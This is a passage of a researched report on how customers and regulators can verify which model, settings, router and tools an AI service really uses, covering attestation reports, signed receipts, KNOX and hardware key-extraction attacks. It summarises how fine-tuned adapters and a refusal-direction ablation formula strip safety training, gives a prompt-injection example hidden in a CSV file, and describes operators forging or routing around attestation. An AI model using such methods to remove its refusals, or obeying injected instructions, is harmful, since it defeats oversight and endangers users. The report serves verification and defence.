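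Small additions to a model can greatly change its behaviour. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used this method to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat, including its 70-billion-weight version, for less than $200 per model. The largest version then refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two tests.

Duddu and He's system hashes adapters with the main weights, so a relying party would notice an unexpected one. Chantasantitam and colleagues include an adapter's hash in their proof of how a developer fine-tuned a model. Their receipt for a single answer has only one entry for the model, so the measured software must ensure that this entry covers everything it adds to the weights.

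Activations are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while processing a request. Software can change these directly and leave every weight alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. In each, they found one direction in the activations that largely controlled whether the model refused. If *r* is this direction, scaled to length 1, and *x* is a set of activations, the following step removes it:

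x′ = x − (r · x) r

After this edit, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made them refuse harmless ones. The first edit can also be written permanently into the weights, and Lu and colleagues used a model altered this way as their copy without refusals. Editing the weights changes their hash, but making the equivalent edit at run time does not.

Such an edit needs little storage, since the direction fits in 16 KB for a model with 8,192 activations at each position. Checking the weights as the server reads them from disk can't detect the edit, because the edit happens later. Reviewers have to confirm that the measured code either makes no such edits or hashes and reports any file of directions it uses.

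### Numerical faults in the serving code

Infrastructure bugs can make a model produce the wrong words even when its weights and settings are right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of worse answers in August and September 2025 to such bugs alone. One was a routing error, and another, caused by a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips, sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

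The remaining bug had a longer history. Anthropic's models computed token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the code for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token disagreed, and sometimes the model could not choose that token. Anthropic worked around the problem in December 2024.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault. A fast method of finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (how many requests the chip processes together). The same prompt could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. It has since switched to an exact method and now uses 32-bit numbers for more of the steps.

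If a launch measurement had covered the sampling code and the compiler's settings, it would have changed with the rewrite. Outsiders would have known that Anthropic had changed something, but they would have needed tests to find out that the new version was worse, and Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The measurement couldn't have recorded the batch size, because that depends on how many people are using the service at any given moment.

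Anthropic runs its models on Amazon, NVIDIA and Google chips, each with its own optimisations. It aims for the same quality on all three, but a relying party would need reference values for each version of the software. A test on NVIDIA hardware would not have found the two TPU faults.

### Putting the settings into the proof

The operator can build a setting into the measured image, put a hash of it in the attestation report, or record it in a signed receipt for each answer.

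Building a setting into the image is easiest for the relying party, because any change to it alters the launch measurement. This suits settings that rarely change, such as compiler options. It would be awkward for a system prompt, since every edit would require a new image, a new reference value and a restart. System prompts can change quickly; Anthropic added its instruction about answer length and withdrew it within four days.

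To put settings in the report instead, the enclave's software reads them from a file, called a configuration manifest here, and hashes the file. It can add this hash to the 64 bytes that already link the report to the customer's connection:

report data = SHA-512(public key ‖ nonce ‖ SHA-256(manifest))

The customer receives the manifest with the report and recomputes its hash. A reviewer then has to approve the software only once, and the inspector can approve each new manifest. The software must use exactly the file it hashed. If it accepts changes while running, it must add each one to a run-time register, or the customer's report will describe settings that no longer apply.

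Settings that vary between requests belong in the receipt, which could take this form:

Sign(h_weights, h_manifest, h_input, temperature, top-p, effort, seed, h_answer, nonce)

Here h_input is the hash of the complete text given to the model, including everything the operator added. The receipts Chantasantitam and colleagues designed have no entries for sampling settings.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, built a simple version of such a receipt for records of what an AI agent did. A security chip signs a statement that combines the hash of the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce, and one of the chip's registers holds a measurement of the model. The checking software accepted a good record and detected a changed model measurement, a replayed statement and a forged outcome. But the chip was simulated in software and the model measurement was a placeholder,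 so the trial shows that the protocol works but not that real hardware would resist an attack. Sokolov adds that reproducing an answer would also require the sampling settings and the exact state of the random number generator.

### An example of a configuration manifest

For the Brazilian customer of the Singapore host, a manifest might look like this. The values are invented.

| Field | Entry | What the customer learns |
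|---|---|---|
| Model files | Hash of the folder manifest | The weights, tokenizer and chat template match the inspected snapshot |
| Adapters | None | No separate weights retrain the model |
| Activation edits | None | No added step changes the model's internal numbers |
| Number format | 8-bit weights, 16-bit activations | The server uses the precision that the inspector tested |
| System prompt | Salted hash | The prompt is the inspected one, though its text stays secret |
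| Customer prompt | Allowed, up to 2,000 tokens, after the system prompt | A business may add instructions that the inspector hasn't read |
| Temperature | 0 to 1, default 0.7 | No request can use a higher temperature; the receipt gives the actual value |
| Top-p | 0.95, fixed | Neither the host nor a user can change it |
| Seed | Drawn inside the enclave | The host can't choose a seed to get the answer it wants |
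| Reasoning effort | Medium or high, default high | The host can't silently switch to low effort |
| Output filter | Hash of its weights, threshold 0.8 | The inspected filter is active and equally strict |
| If the filter acts | Refuse | No other model takes over the answer |

The host could write anything in the manifest, so the entries are evidence only if the measured code takes its settings from the manifest, enforces the limits and rejects any setting that the manifest doesn't list. "Adapters: none" would be worthless if a hidden option could still load an adapter. A reviewer has to check the code for such options, and the customer has to know that the reviewer examined the version now running.

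As with the weight hash, the customer needs a signed value from the inspector. If CAISI had signed the same manifest hash along with its results, the customer could check everything in the table with one comparison.

### Secret prompts, customers' prompts and users' choices

Operators often treat their system prompts as trade secrets, and some prompts describe safeguards that attackers would like to study. With a salted hash, the operator can show the prompt only to the inspector, who tests the model with it and signs the hash. The relying party then depends on the inspector's judgement, much as it does with secret test questions.

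Some prompts also change with every conversation because they include the date, the user's location or notes from earlier chats, so the hash of the full text would be different each time. A practical solution is to put the fixed template in the manifest and the inserted text in the receipt. The software should limit what can go into the template's gaps, or an operator could insert new instructions where the date belongs.

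Prompts written by business customers are harder to inspect. If a Brazilian bank builds an assistant on the Singapore host's service, instructions that neither the host nor CAISI wrote affect the bank's clients. A large operator may have thousands of such customers, too many for an inspector to test all their prompts. The receipt can at least contain a separate hash of the bank's prompt, signed by the bank. After a harmful answer, a regulator could ask the bank for the text and check it against the receipt to see whether the bank or the host had added the instruction. Before deployment, an inspector can test the model with a sample of ordinary and malicious customer prompts. The results would suggest how well the safeguards hold up, but wouldn't guarantee anything about the bank's prompt.

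When users choose a setting themselves, they know what they asked for, and a receipt with the actual values gives them the evidence they need that the server complied. But few people change a default. After Anthropic lowered the default effort level in its coding tool to medium, it added notices and a selector, but most users stayed at medium. An inspector should therefore test the default with particular care, even if the operator describes the setting as the user's choice.

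### Why approving a range is difficult

Operators would prefer not to return to the inspector for every small change. The inspector could instead approve a range for each setting, for example any temperature from 0 to 1. The trouble is that settings act together. Consider a service that allows five temperatures, three values of top-p, four effort levels, ten system prompts, two filter settings and two number formats:

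5 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 2,400 combinations

Chantasantitam and colleagues ran MMLU on a small model in their enclave in 476 seconds. At that speed, running it on every combination of settings would take 13 days. Larger models and longer safety tests would take far longer, and each new setting would multiply the total.

Testing only the ends of each range saves time but can miss faults in between. Anthropic's sampling fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its instruction about answer length did harm when combined with other prompt changes. If one combination in 2,400 is dangerous, 100 random tests have about a 4% chance of finding it. An inspector could also arrange the tests so that every pair of values occurs together, which takes at least 50 runs here because there are ten prompts and five temperatures. This would expose faults caused by two settings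 but could miss one that needs three. A dishonest operator could work out which combinations were not tested and switch the service to one of them after the inspection.

A safer approach is to approve a short list of complete configurations. Lu and colleagues use lists of six to nine configurations to define what an honest service may do. Each configuration fixes the sampling settings, reasoning mode, operator's prompt and number format. A service passes only if a single configuration accounts for all the evidence, so an operator can't combine the prompt from one with the sampling settings from another. In an attested service, the inspector could test each configuration and sign its manifest hash. The operator could then switch between configurations freely, but even a one-line change to the system prompt would have to wait for an inspection.

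## Do routers and tools escape the attestation?

An inspector who signs a list of configurations has approved what one server may do. A large service has many servers behind a router, but an attestation report describes only the machine that signed it. Suppose the Singapore host runs its router as an ordinary program outside any enclave. The Brazilian customer could then receive a valid report and an answer from the wrong model:

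1. The customer's software asks for an attestation report. The router passes this on to machine A, which runs the inspected version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The report is genuine and contains the right weight hash.
2. The customer asks about the dose of a medicine. The encrypted connection ends at the router, which reads the question.
3. The router sees that this isn't a benchmark question and sends it to machine B, which runs a smaller model.
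4. The router returns B's answer under the name "DeepSeek V4 Pro".

Everything in A's report is true, but A never received the question. Tying the connection's key to the report prevents this only if the customer's software requires the encrypted connection to end inside A.

Moving the router into an enclave doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the report then describes only the router. Phala sells access to AI models through an attested gateway. According to its *Provider Verification*, the gateway can pass a request to a provider whose machines have no attestation. The receipt then records that verification failed and that the customer hadn't required it, but a customer who checked only the gateway's report would find nothing wrong.

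Readers can easily mistake which machine a report covers. Phala's *Attestation report* notes that an older version of Phala's interface returned the model server's attestation. The same address now returns the gateway's attestation, and the evidence about the model's server has moved to the receipt.

### Routing in current services

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a group of models behind a router, which chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. Smaller versions took over when users reached their usage limits. The router broke down for part of launch day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem much less capable. That September, Lex (2025) reported in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that some GPT-5 prompts went to another model that OpenAI hadn't documented. This evidence is weak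 because it comes from a single user who relied on an AI model to analyse the data.

Anthropic passes some Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, and it now switches models for some requests to other models too. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, it switches some Opus 5.5 requests about cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 and some about biology to Opus 5. The classifiers that trigger a switch examine everything the model reads, including files, stored memories and web search results, so a web page the user never saw can change which model answers.

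Anthropic's apps show a notice after a switch between models and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Developers using the API have to look more carefully. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that if a classifier blocks Fable 5 before any text reaches the customer, the stream starts with Opus 4.8's answer, with no event marking the switch. Later messages in the conversation may go straight to Opus 4.8, again without a marker. If the block comes midway, Opus 4.8 continues from the text Fable 5 has already produced, so a single answer comes from two sets of weights. The usage record at the end lists every model involved, but it is Anthropic's own statement, not hardware evidence.

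The same prompt can also produce different results depending on traffic. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit, the API returns a refusal instead of the fallback answer.

Inspectors have to decide which of these arrangements to test. By default, automatic switching is on in Anthropic's apps and off in its API. Inspect, UK AISI's software for running model tests, lets a tester name up to three fallback models, although Anthropic permits only Opus 4.8 as a fallback for Fable 5. A tester who names none will record a refusal where app users would get an answer from Opus 4.8.

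### Keeping requests on approved machines

An operator can prevent the router from substituting an unattested machine by having customers encrypt each request to a key that only attested machines hold. A key service releases the private key to a machine only after checking its attestation report. The router can still send the encrypted request to machine B, but B can't read it, so the substitution produces an error instead of an answer. Apple's devices use a form of this when they encrypt requests to servers whose measurements have been logged.

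If every genuine enclave in the data centre holds the same key, the router can send a request to one running a cheaper model. Each approved configuration therefore needs its own key, which the service releases only to machines that report the matching weight and manifest hashes. The router can still read the customer's account, the size of the request and the time, and can use these to decide who waits longest.

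Prem, another company that serves models from enclaves, uses software on the customer's side to check the attestation evidence. The software then sends the encrypted request with a session number that links it to the attested machines. Prem warns that this doesn't prove every detail of how its system schedules requests or balances load. It adds that the model name in the answer is no substitute for evidence about the machine.

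When a service has to read a request to choose a model, as a safety fallback does, the request can't stay encrypted through the router. The router then has to run in an enclave, with a measured list of the models it may use. For each model, the list gives the weight hash, the manifest hash and the conditions for choosing it. Before forwarding a request, the router gets an attestation report from the next machine, checks it against the list and encrypts the request to that machine's key.

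Phala's gateway follows much of this path. It verifies the provider's machine before forwarding the prompt, and Phala's *Private Inference* shows seven providers behind the one gateway, including Tinfoil. According to Phala's *Attested Routing*, the customer decides how strict the gateway should be:

| Customer's setting | Where the prompt may go | If no such machine is available |
|---|---|---|
| None (the default) | Any provider, attested or not | The request fails only if no provider can serve it |
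| Attested machines only | Any machine the gateway has recently verified | The request fails and the prompt stays in the gateway |
| A named session | One particular verified connection | The request fails, even if another attested machine is free |

Even with the strictest setting, the customer learns that the prompt reached a genuine enclave, but usually not that the enclave had loaded the inspected weights. Phala says that it can't generally prove where a model's weights came from, and tells customers to treat an "unknown" entry as unproven. It also acknowledges that the request is readable inside its gateway, so customers depend on the gateway's code for privacy as well as routing.

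The outside audit *Is private inference real yet?* found a more basic weakness in Phala's own models. On May 5, 2026, all of them started from development images that let the operator log in remotely. The script that set up this access was part of the measured software, so the attestation was valid, and the audit concluded that no check by the customer could fix this weakness. It rated these models Stage 0 and Tinfoil Stage 1. Phala may have replaced the images since.

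A measured router can also follow its rules while acting on false information. If a rule permits a smaller model when the large one is busy, the host, which controls the network, can delay the large model's replies until the router classifies that model as overloaded. This would not change the router's measurement. The rule could instead require the router to return an error, which would make the cheating visible but cause more requests to fail.

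If the router chooses another model, the customer can find out from a signed receipt. Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* describes one that records the selected route, the result of the check on the provider's machine, and hashes of the request and answer at each stage. The hash of the original request also covers the customer's routing setting, so the customer can later prove that they asked for an attested machine. But the receipt arrives after the prompt has gone out, so it can't prevent the substitution.

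A receipt also has to give a weight hash, not just a model's name. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft internet standard for such receipts, includes hashes of the model, the input and the output. The draft leaves chains of several models to a future version, so it does not yet have a standard way to describe an answer that one model began and another finished.

### Are there other servers?

With all these measures in place, the Brazilian customer can verify each answer it receives. A regulator, however, wants to know about the answers everyone else receives. A report from an approved server shows that the server exists, but the operator may also have servers that produce no reports.

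Spot checks help if the operator can't predict them. Suppose it sends a share *q* of all requests to an unapproved model at random, and customers check *n* receipts. The chance that they find at least one bad or missing receipt is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If the operator diverts 1% of requests, 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching it. This holds only if the operator can't tell who is checking. Customers reveal that they are checking when they ask for an attestation report or set "attested machines only" in a request. The operator could then divert only other customers' requests, and no number of checks would expose it. It is therefore safer if every copy of the customer software checks by default.

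Services also treat users differently for legitimate reasons. Anthropic considers "a range of account trust signals" when refining its classifiers, and gives verified security and life sciences organisations less restricted access. OpenAI planned to open GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first. A rule requiring identical treatment for all users would forbid this. A workable rule would list the approved configurations and who may receive each, but the operator would decide who qualifies using its own account records, which lie outside the enclave.

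In a 2025 report for RAND, a US research organisation, Baker and colleagues treat completeness as a separate part of verifying an agreement between states. The verifying state has to check the declared uses of AI chips, and also look for undeclared uses of known data centres and for undeclared data centres. They note that a cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks.

For known data centres, they propose that AI chips sign a certificate for every piece of work, stating which model produced which output. The operator must not be able to delete a certificate or avoid creating one. A secure counter, a number in protected storage that can only go up, can reveal deletions. If certificates are numbered in sequence and the verifier receives 1,041 and 1,043, it knows 1,042 is missing. The counter can't reveal work that never triggered a certificate, so the chip must also refuse to run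 any system software that lacks the logging function. Baker and colleagues add that identifying the weights is hard if the operator disguises them.

In compute accounting, the verifier estimates the total work from outside, for example from power use, and compares it with the declared work, so it doesn't rely on the chips to report their own work. If 10,000 chips were busy for 240,000 chip-hours in a day and the certificates cover only 200,000, the operator has to account for the other 40,000. Declared jobs that run unusually slowly, or power readings that don't fit those jobs, may also be signs of undeclared work. A model that needs less compute than the declared one uses less power, so the verifier has to look for shortfalls as well as excesses.

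Neither method would reveal a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. To address this, Baker and colleagues consider chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence. The verifier issues the licence after seeing the chip's certificates, so chips in a hidden data centre would soon become useless. This gives the verifier the power to shut down another country's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the operator's own designated chips grant licences while the verifier watches. Chips made before the scheme wouldn't need licences, so someone would have to find them another way.

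These proposals suit agreements about very large computing projects. Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for months, but an operator could serve a cheaper model to a few chosen customers from a single machine with eight GPUs. An operator could also forward requests to another company's service, as Phala's gateway does. The work would then run on chips the operator doesn't own, so its own accounts would balance unless the other company also took part in the scheme.

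### How much the surrounding software matters

On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games in which players have to work out the rules. Fewer actions earn a higher score. The model played through a harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

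With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness used features designed by OpenAI, which kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings, so a comparison at equal effort is fairer:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
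|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At equal reasoning effort, switching the harness changed the score by 35.9 to 80.5 points. Reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but it made little difference with OpenAI's features.

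OpenAI had found a similar effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its private reasoning and summarised old messages. The official harness at the time discarded that reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI has an interest in favourable tests, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

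An inspector who tested for a dangerous ability with a plain harness could badly underestimate what users of the finished product can do, although success at games doesn't measure danger and changing the harness may have less effect on other tasks. If the harness runs on another machine, a report on the model's server wouldn't reveal the difference, as with the effort setting in Claude Code.

Tools extend the problem because they keep changing after the inspection. A search index takes in new pages every hour. A code sandbox, a protected space where the model runs programs, may receive new software libraries. A memory store holds different notes for each user, and a third-party service can change its behaviour without notice. The model's server can keep sending the same valid report throughout.

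The operator can include some tools in the proof by running the code sandbox from a measured image, hashing a fixed copy of the search index, and listing both in the configuration manifest. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a sandbox, where the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a maze solver and a program to predict guards' movements. Measuring the image would show which sandbox Astra started with, but the programs it wrote would need separate entries in the session record. Live web pages and outside services can't be fixed in advance.

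### KNOX and the limits of a tool list

An operator can at least control which tools a model calls and what requests it sends them. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, October 2026) describes a system for regulators who want to test AI agents before release. The system runs in an Intel enclave with an NVIDIA H100 GPU and divides the work between models so that the planning model never reads the tools' output.

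1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes an ordered list of tool calls with their exact settings, and the enclave signs it. The signed policy also names the relevant privacy laws, the operating system functions that the tools may use, and the conditions for stopping.
2. A second model carries out the plan and proposes one tool call at a time.
3. A monitor hashes each proposed call and compares it with the hash of the next call in the plan. If they differ, the monitor blocks the call.
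4. The system records every call, result and decision, along with the weight hash of each model that took part.

In one example, the plan is to summarise report.csv and email an auditor. If someone has hidden an instruction in the file to send the email to another address, the second model may follow it. The changed address gives a different hash, so the email is not sent.

The record is a chain of hashes that works like a run-time register, except that each step also includes the entry's number. The hardware signs the final value together with a hash of how the entries connect. Several regulators can check the same record independently. Sokolov treats whether an action was authorised and whether the machine is intact as separate questions that need joint evidence, and KNOX provides some evidence for each.

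Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with three executing models of 8 to 14 billion weights and simulated versions of 333 tools. The monitor blocked every call that departed from the plan and no others. The added recording and signing took less than 1% of the running time. Checks against privacy law were less reliable because another AI model performs them. With one of the executing models, these checks stopped only 81.8% of the unlawful disclosures.

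The tools returned placeholder text, so the trial doesn't show how well KNOX would work with real services. An exact plan also leaves an agent little room to adapt. If a search reveals that the useful document is somewhere unexpected, the monitor will block the agent from opening it. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a regulator's test, where the share of blocked calls is a useful result, but a commercial service would probably find it too restrictive.

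A tool can also misbehave internally, where the monitor can't see it. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of forbidden uses of the operating system, and filters in the Linux kernel stopped the rest. Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could use these filters to keep agents off the network, and that regulators could confirm afterwards that the kernel had enforced the ban. But they acknowledge that the hardware report doesn't directly show that the filters were installed. A regulator would have to rely on a review of the measured code that installs them, unless KNOX adds the filters to a run-time register, as they propose for future work.

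KNOX can't verify what a remote tool returns, because the tool runs on someone else's machine. If the Brazilian customer's question about a medicine leads to a web search, KNOX can show that the plan allowed the search and record the returned text. If that text gives ten times the correct dose, the search still matches the plan and every hash is valid. Duddu and colleagues state that the record "asserts nothing about the content" of tool outputs. The search company could sign its results or run its own enclave, which would show who supplied the page and with what software, but the dose would still be wrong.

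## Can the owner of the hardware forge the proof, and would a rival state accept it?

KNOX's record, like the attestation reports and receipts in earlier sections, ends in a hardware signature. The signature is convincing because its key should exist only inside a genuine chip, which signs only what it has measured. Anyone else who had the key could forge a signed report with the right measurement and weight hash for a server that runs a different model.

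Such a forgery would falsely claim that a particular machine had loaded the file, and the customer has no other evidence for that claim. The weight hash itself would remain unbroken, since nobody would have found a second file with the same hash.

Two parties could sign false reports, the chip's manufacturer and its operator. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the manufacturer knows either the chip's signing key or the secret from which the key is derived. The operator, which is the party under suspicion, may keep the chip in its own building for years and could try to extract the key.

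### Known attacks and the vendors' replies

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that this risk was practical by breaking the protections of current Intel and AMD server processors with equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of its operating system, both of which an operator has on its own servers.

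On Intel machines, the researchers obtained keys that let them sign any attestation report they liked without running an enclave. The machines had the latest security updates and Intel's fully trusted status, so a customer who rejected outdated machines would still have accepted the forgeries.

On AMD's newest server processors, they instead obtained a signing key that software inside an enclave was using. This is also a concern for the Brazilian customer, whose connection depends on a private key that must never leave the enclave. If the Singapore host could copy that key, it could show a genuine AMD report and then answer from another machine.

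The attack also undermined the evidence from NVIDIA's GPUs, and the researchers didn't need to extract a GPU's key to do it. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI software without enclave protection. The researchers told SecurityWeek that this worked because NVIDIA's system relies on the processor's enclave to connect the GPU to the rest of the machine.

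Neither processor company promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on two earlier physical attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't repair the weakness in its current processors. An older Intel design for personal computers had stronger memory protection but could encrypt only 512 MB. Intel weakened that protection in the server version to reach 1 TB, which large AI models need.

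The vendors' position is reasonable for the customers they had in mind, who rent machines in guarded data centres. AMD and Intel never claimed to prevent an AI company from forging a report on its own servers, so they would not be breaking a promise if one did.

Some attacks don't need physical access. In May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026) reported in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that they had used software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of an older generation of AMD server processors. This let them forge valid reports for any firmware version, so a relying party can't exclude the forgeries by requiring recent firmware. It is safer to reject that generation of processors altogether. AMD replied that no action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD does repair flaws it considers in scope, and in a bulletin that same month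 AMD (2026) offered updates for other weaknesses in its secure processor.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attestation report signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a genuine one. The victim would need other evidence of a forgery, such as strange answers from the model or an insider's tip.

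### Proving who has the machine

Chuang and colleagues advise enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud company. To follow this advice, the Brazilian customer must know which company has the machine, and an ordinary attestation report doesn't show that. The Singapore host could say it rents servers from Google while running the same kind of processor in its own office.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check that an enclave is running on one of the cloud company's machines. Many servers contain a TPM, a separate security chip, and the cloud company can certify that this chip belongs to one of its machines. The design checks that the enclave's attestation report and a signed statement from the TPM describe the same machine. The customer then has evidence from the processor's maker about the software, and from the cloud company about the location.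 The prototype ran on Intel machines in Google's cloud. AMD's enclaves lack the run-time registers that the design needs.

Flashbots, a blockchain software company, already uses location checks on Google's cloud. Its post *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'* says that users must still trust the hosting provider.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, maintains a database of machines that it has verified as genuine cloud hardware. According to Sakurai, its members may have to see a machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag before they register it, and a majority must approve each addition. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an account by someone involved in this work, describes a talk from November 2024 on the need for something beyond cloud attestation. The weaknesses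 were already visible then, but nobody had yet built the hardware to exploit them.

Sakurai's own design, TEE Anchor, needs neither a TPM nor a shared database:

1. The organisation that manages a machine reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer. It puts the identifier in a certificate and signs the certificate with its own key.
2. The customer checks the attestation report as usual, then checks the organisation's certificate.
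3. The customer compares the identifiers in the two documents. If they match, the report comes from a processor that the organisation has endorsed.
4. If the organisation sells a machine or stops trusting it, it revokes the certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds. It also works against an attacker who has stolen a signing key from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the identifier of the processor it came from. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), an informational draft from July 2026, describes a similar statement of ownership that Intel is developing for its processors. AMD offers large cloud companies a signing key that identifies them as the operator.

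How much these checks help depends on who has the machines. If the Singapore host rents its servers from Google, a location check is strong evidence, because the host can't open Google's machines and Google gains little from helping it cheat. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party" for this reason.

But if Google serves its own Gemini model, Google is both the operator and the company that vouches for the building. The same problem arises when a state body runs a model in a government data centre. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines, so TEE Anchor can't show that such an organisation is honest.

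An inspector could adapt the design by issuing the certificates itself, for machines it has sealed inside the operator's building. It would revoke a machine's certificate if it found the seal broken. This moves the trust from the operator to the seals and the people who check them, and the inspector would have to visit often enough to notice tampering.

A chip could also prove its approximate location by responding quickly to servers around the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, discusses this method. The chip must sign its response, so an attacker who extracted the key could fake the location as well.

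### Several vendors and revoked keys

Requiring reports from several manufacturers adds little protection if the same attack works on all of them. If an operator had a 10% chance of defeating each of two manufacturers' protections, the chance of defeating both would be 1% if the attempts were independent, but close to 10% if the same method worked on both. TEE.fail worked on both Intel and AMD processors, which suggests that their weaknesses aren't independent.

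In the NVIDIA case, the customer received evidence about both an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU, but the researchers only had to attack the Intel side. A second vendor adds protection only if its chip independently confirms what the server is running and which machine the chip is in. Apple's requirement of at least two independent manufacturers for its newer servers will help to the extent that Apple has achieved this independent confirmation.

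Repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, doesn't give the customer the same protection. The customer's answer comes from one server, and a second vendor's report about a different server is no evidence about that answer.

Revoking a stolen key limits the damage once somebody knows about the theft, because customers' software can then reject new reports that use the key. This works reasonably well when researchers disclose an attack or a cloud company discovers a burglary, but badly when the operator itself took the key, because the operator has no reason to report it.

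Revocation also casts doubt on old receipts. If a key appears on the list in October, a receipt dated March may be genuine or may have been forged later. Customers could record a hash of each receipt in a transparency log when they receive it, which would prove that the receipt existed before October. They still wouldn't know whether the operator had taken the key by March.

Customers may be able to detect heavy use of one stolen key. The certificates identify the processor, so if thousands of customers pooled their reports, they might find that one processor appeared to serve far more requests than a single machine could handle. An operator could avoid this by extracting keys from more machines, but that takes more effort and involves more people who might reveal the scheme.

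### When one rival designs the chips

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies. If the United States and China agreed to deploy only inspected models, these chipmakers would be under suspicion as well as the chips' owner. Baker and colleagues warn that the hardest case for hardware security is a machine operated by the suspected party and supplied by a company the checking party doesn't trust.

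| Who checks whom | Whose chips | Main risk for the checking state |
|---|---|---|
| The US checks China | American | China has the chips and could extract a key |
| China checks the US | American | The US has the chips and could also pressure their designer |
| The US checks China | Chinese | China has the chips and could also pressure their designer |
| China checks the US | Chinese | The US has the chips and could extract a key |

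A government could pressure a designer to sign a false report or certificate. The signature would be mathematically valid, so checking it couldn't expose the falsehood. A public log of chip certificates would reveal certificates for chips that don't exist, if somebody compared the log with an inventory. It wouldn't reveal a manufacturer that used an existing chip's secret to sign in that chip's name.

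Governments have tried to compel technology companies to sign software. In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone by producing and signing a special version of its software. Apple objected, and the government dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether the order was lawful. A rival state would have to assume that a similar order could succeed, perhaps in secret.

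The designer could also build in a hidden flaw, or back door. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged back-door risks in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed to US proposals for tracking exported chips but published no technical evidence of a back door. NVIDIA denied that its chips had any. Outsiders couldn't verify the denial, because proving that a chip has no hidden function requires access to its design.

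The dispute also shows that features meant for verification can make a buyer more suspicious. A location check or an expiring licence would help one state monitor another's chips, but both resemble the tracking and remote shutdown that China's regulator feared. A buyer might reject a chip because of such a feature, even if the feature worked exactly as described.

China could avoid relying on American processors. Hygon, a Chinese company that began with designs licensed from AMD, sells server processors with an enclave feature called China Secure Virtualization and certifies them with its own keys. This would address China's concern about American signatures, but a US inspector would then have to trust a company under Chinese jurisdiction.

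Countries outside the rivalry have a milder version of the same problem. Brazil's government probably doesn't expect the United States to forge a report about a Singapore company's server, but it has no independent way to check the manufacturer's keys. Its decision to accept the report therefore depends on a political judgement about the manufacturer's home country as well as a technical assessment.

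### Six challenges for on-chip proof

Baker and colleagues give six reasons why states can't yet be confident in the security features of AI chips. The same reasons apply to the processors that work alongside them.

| Challenge | What Baker and colleagues found |
|---|---|
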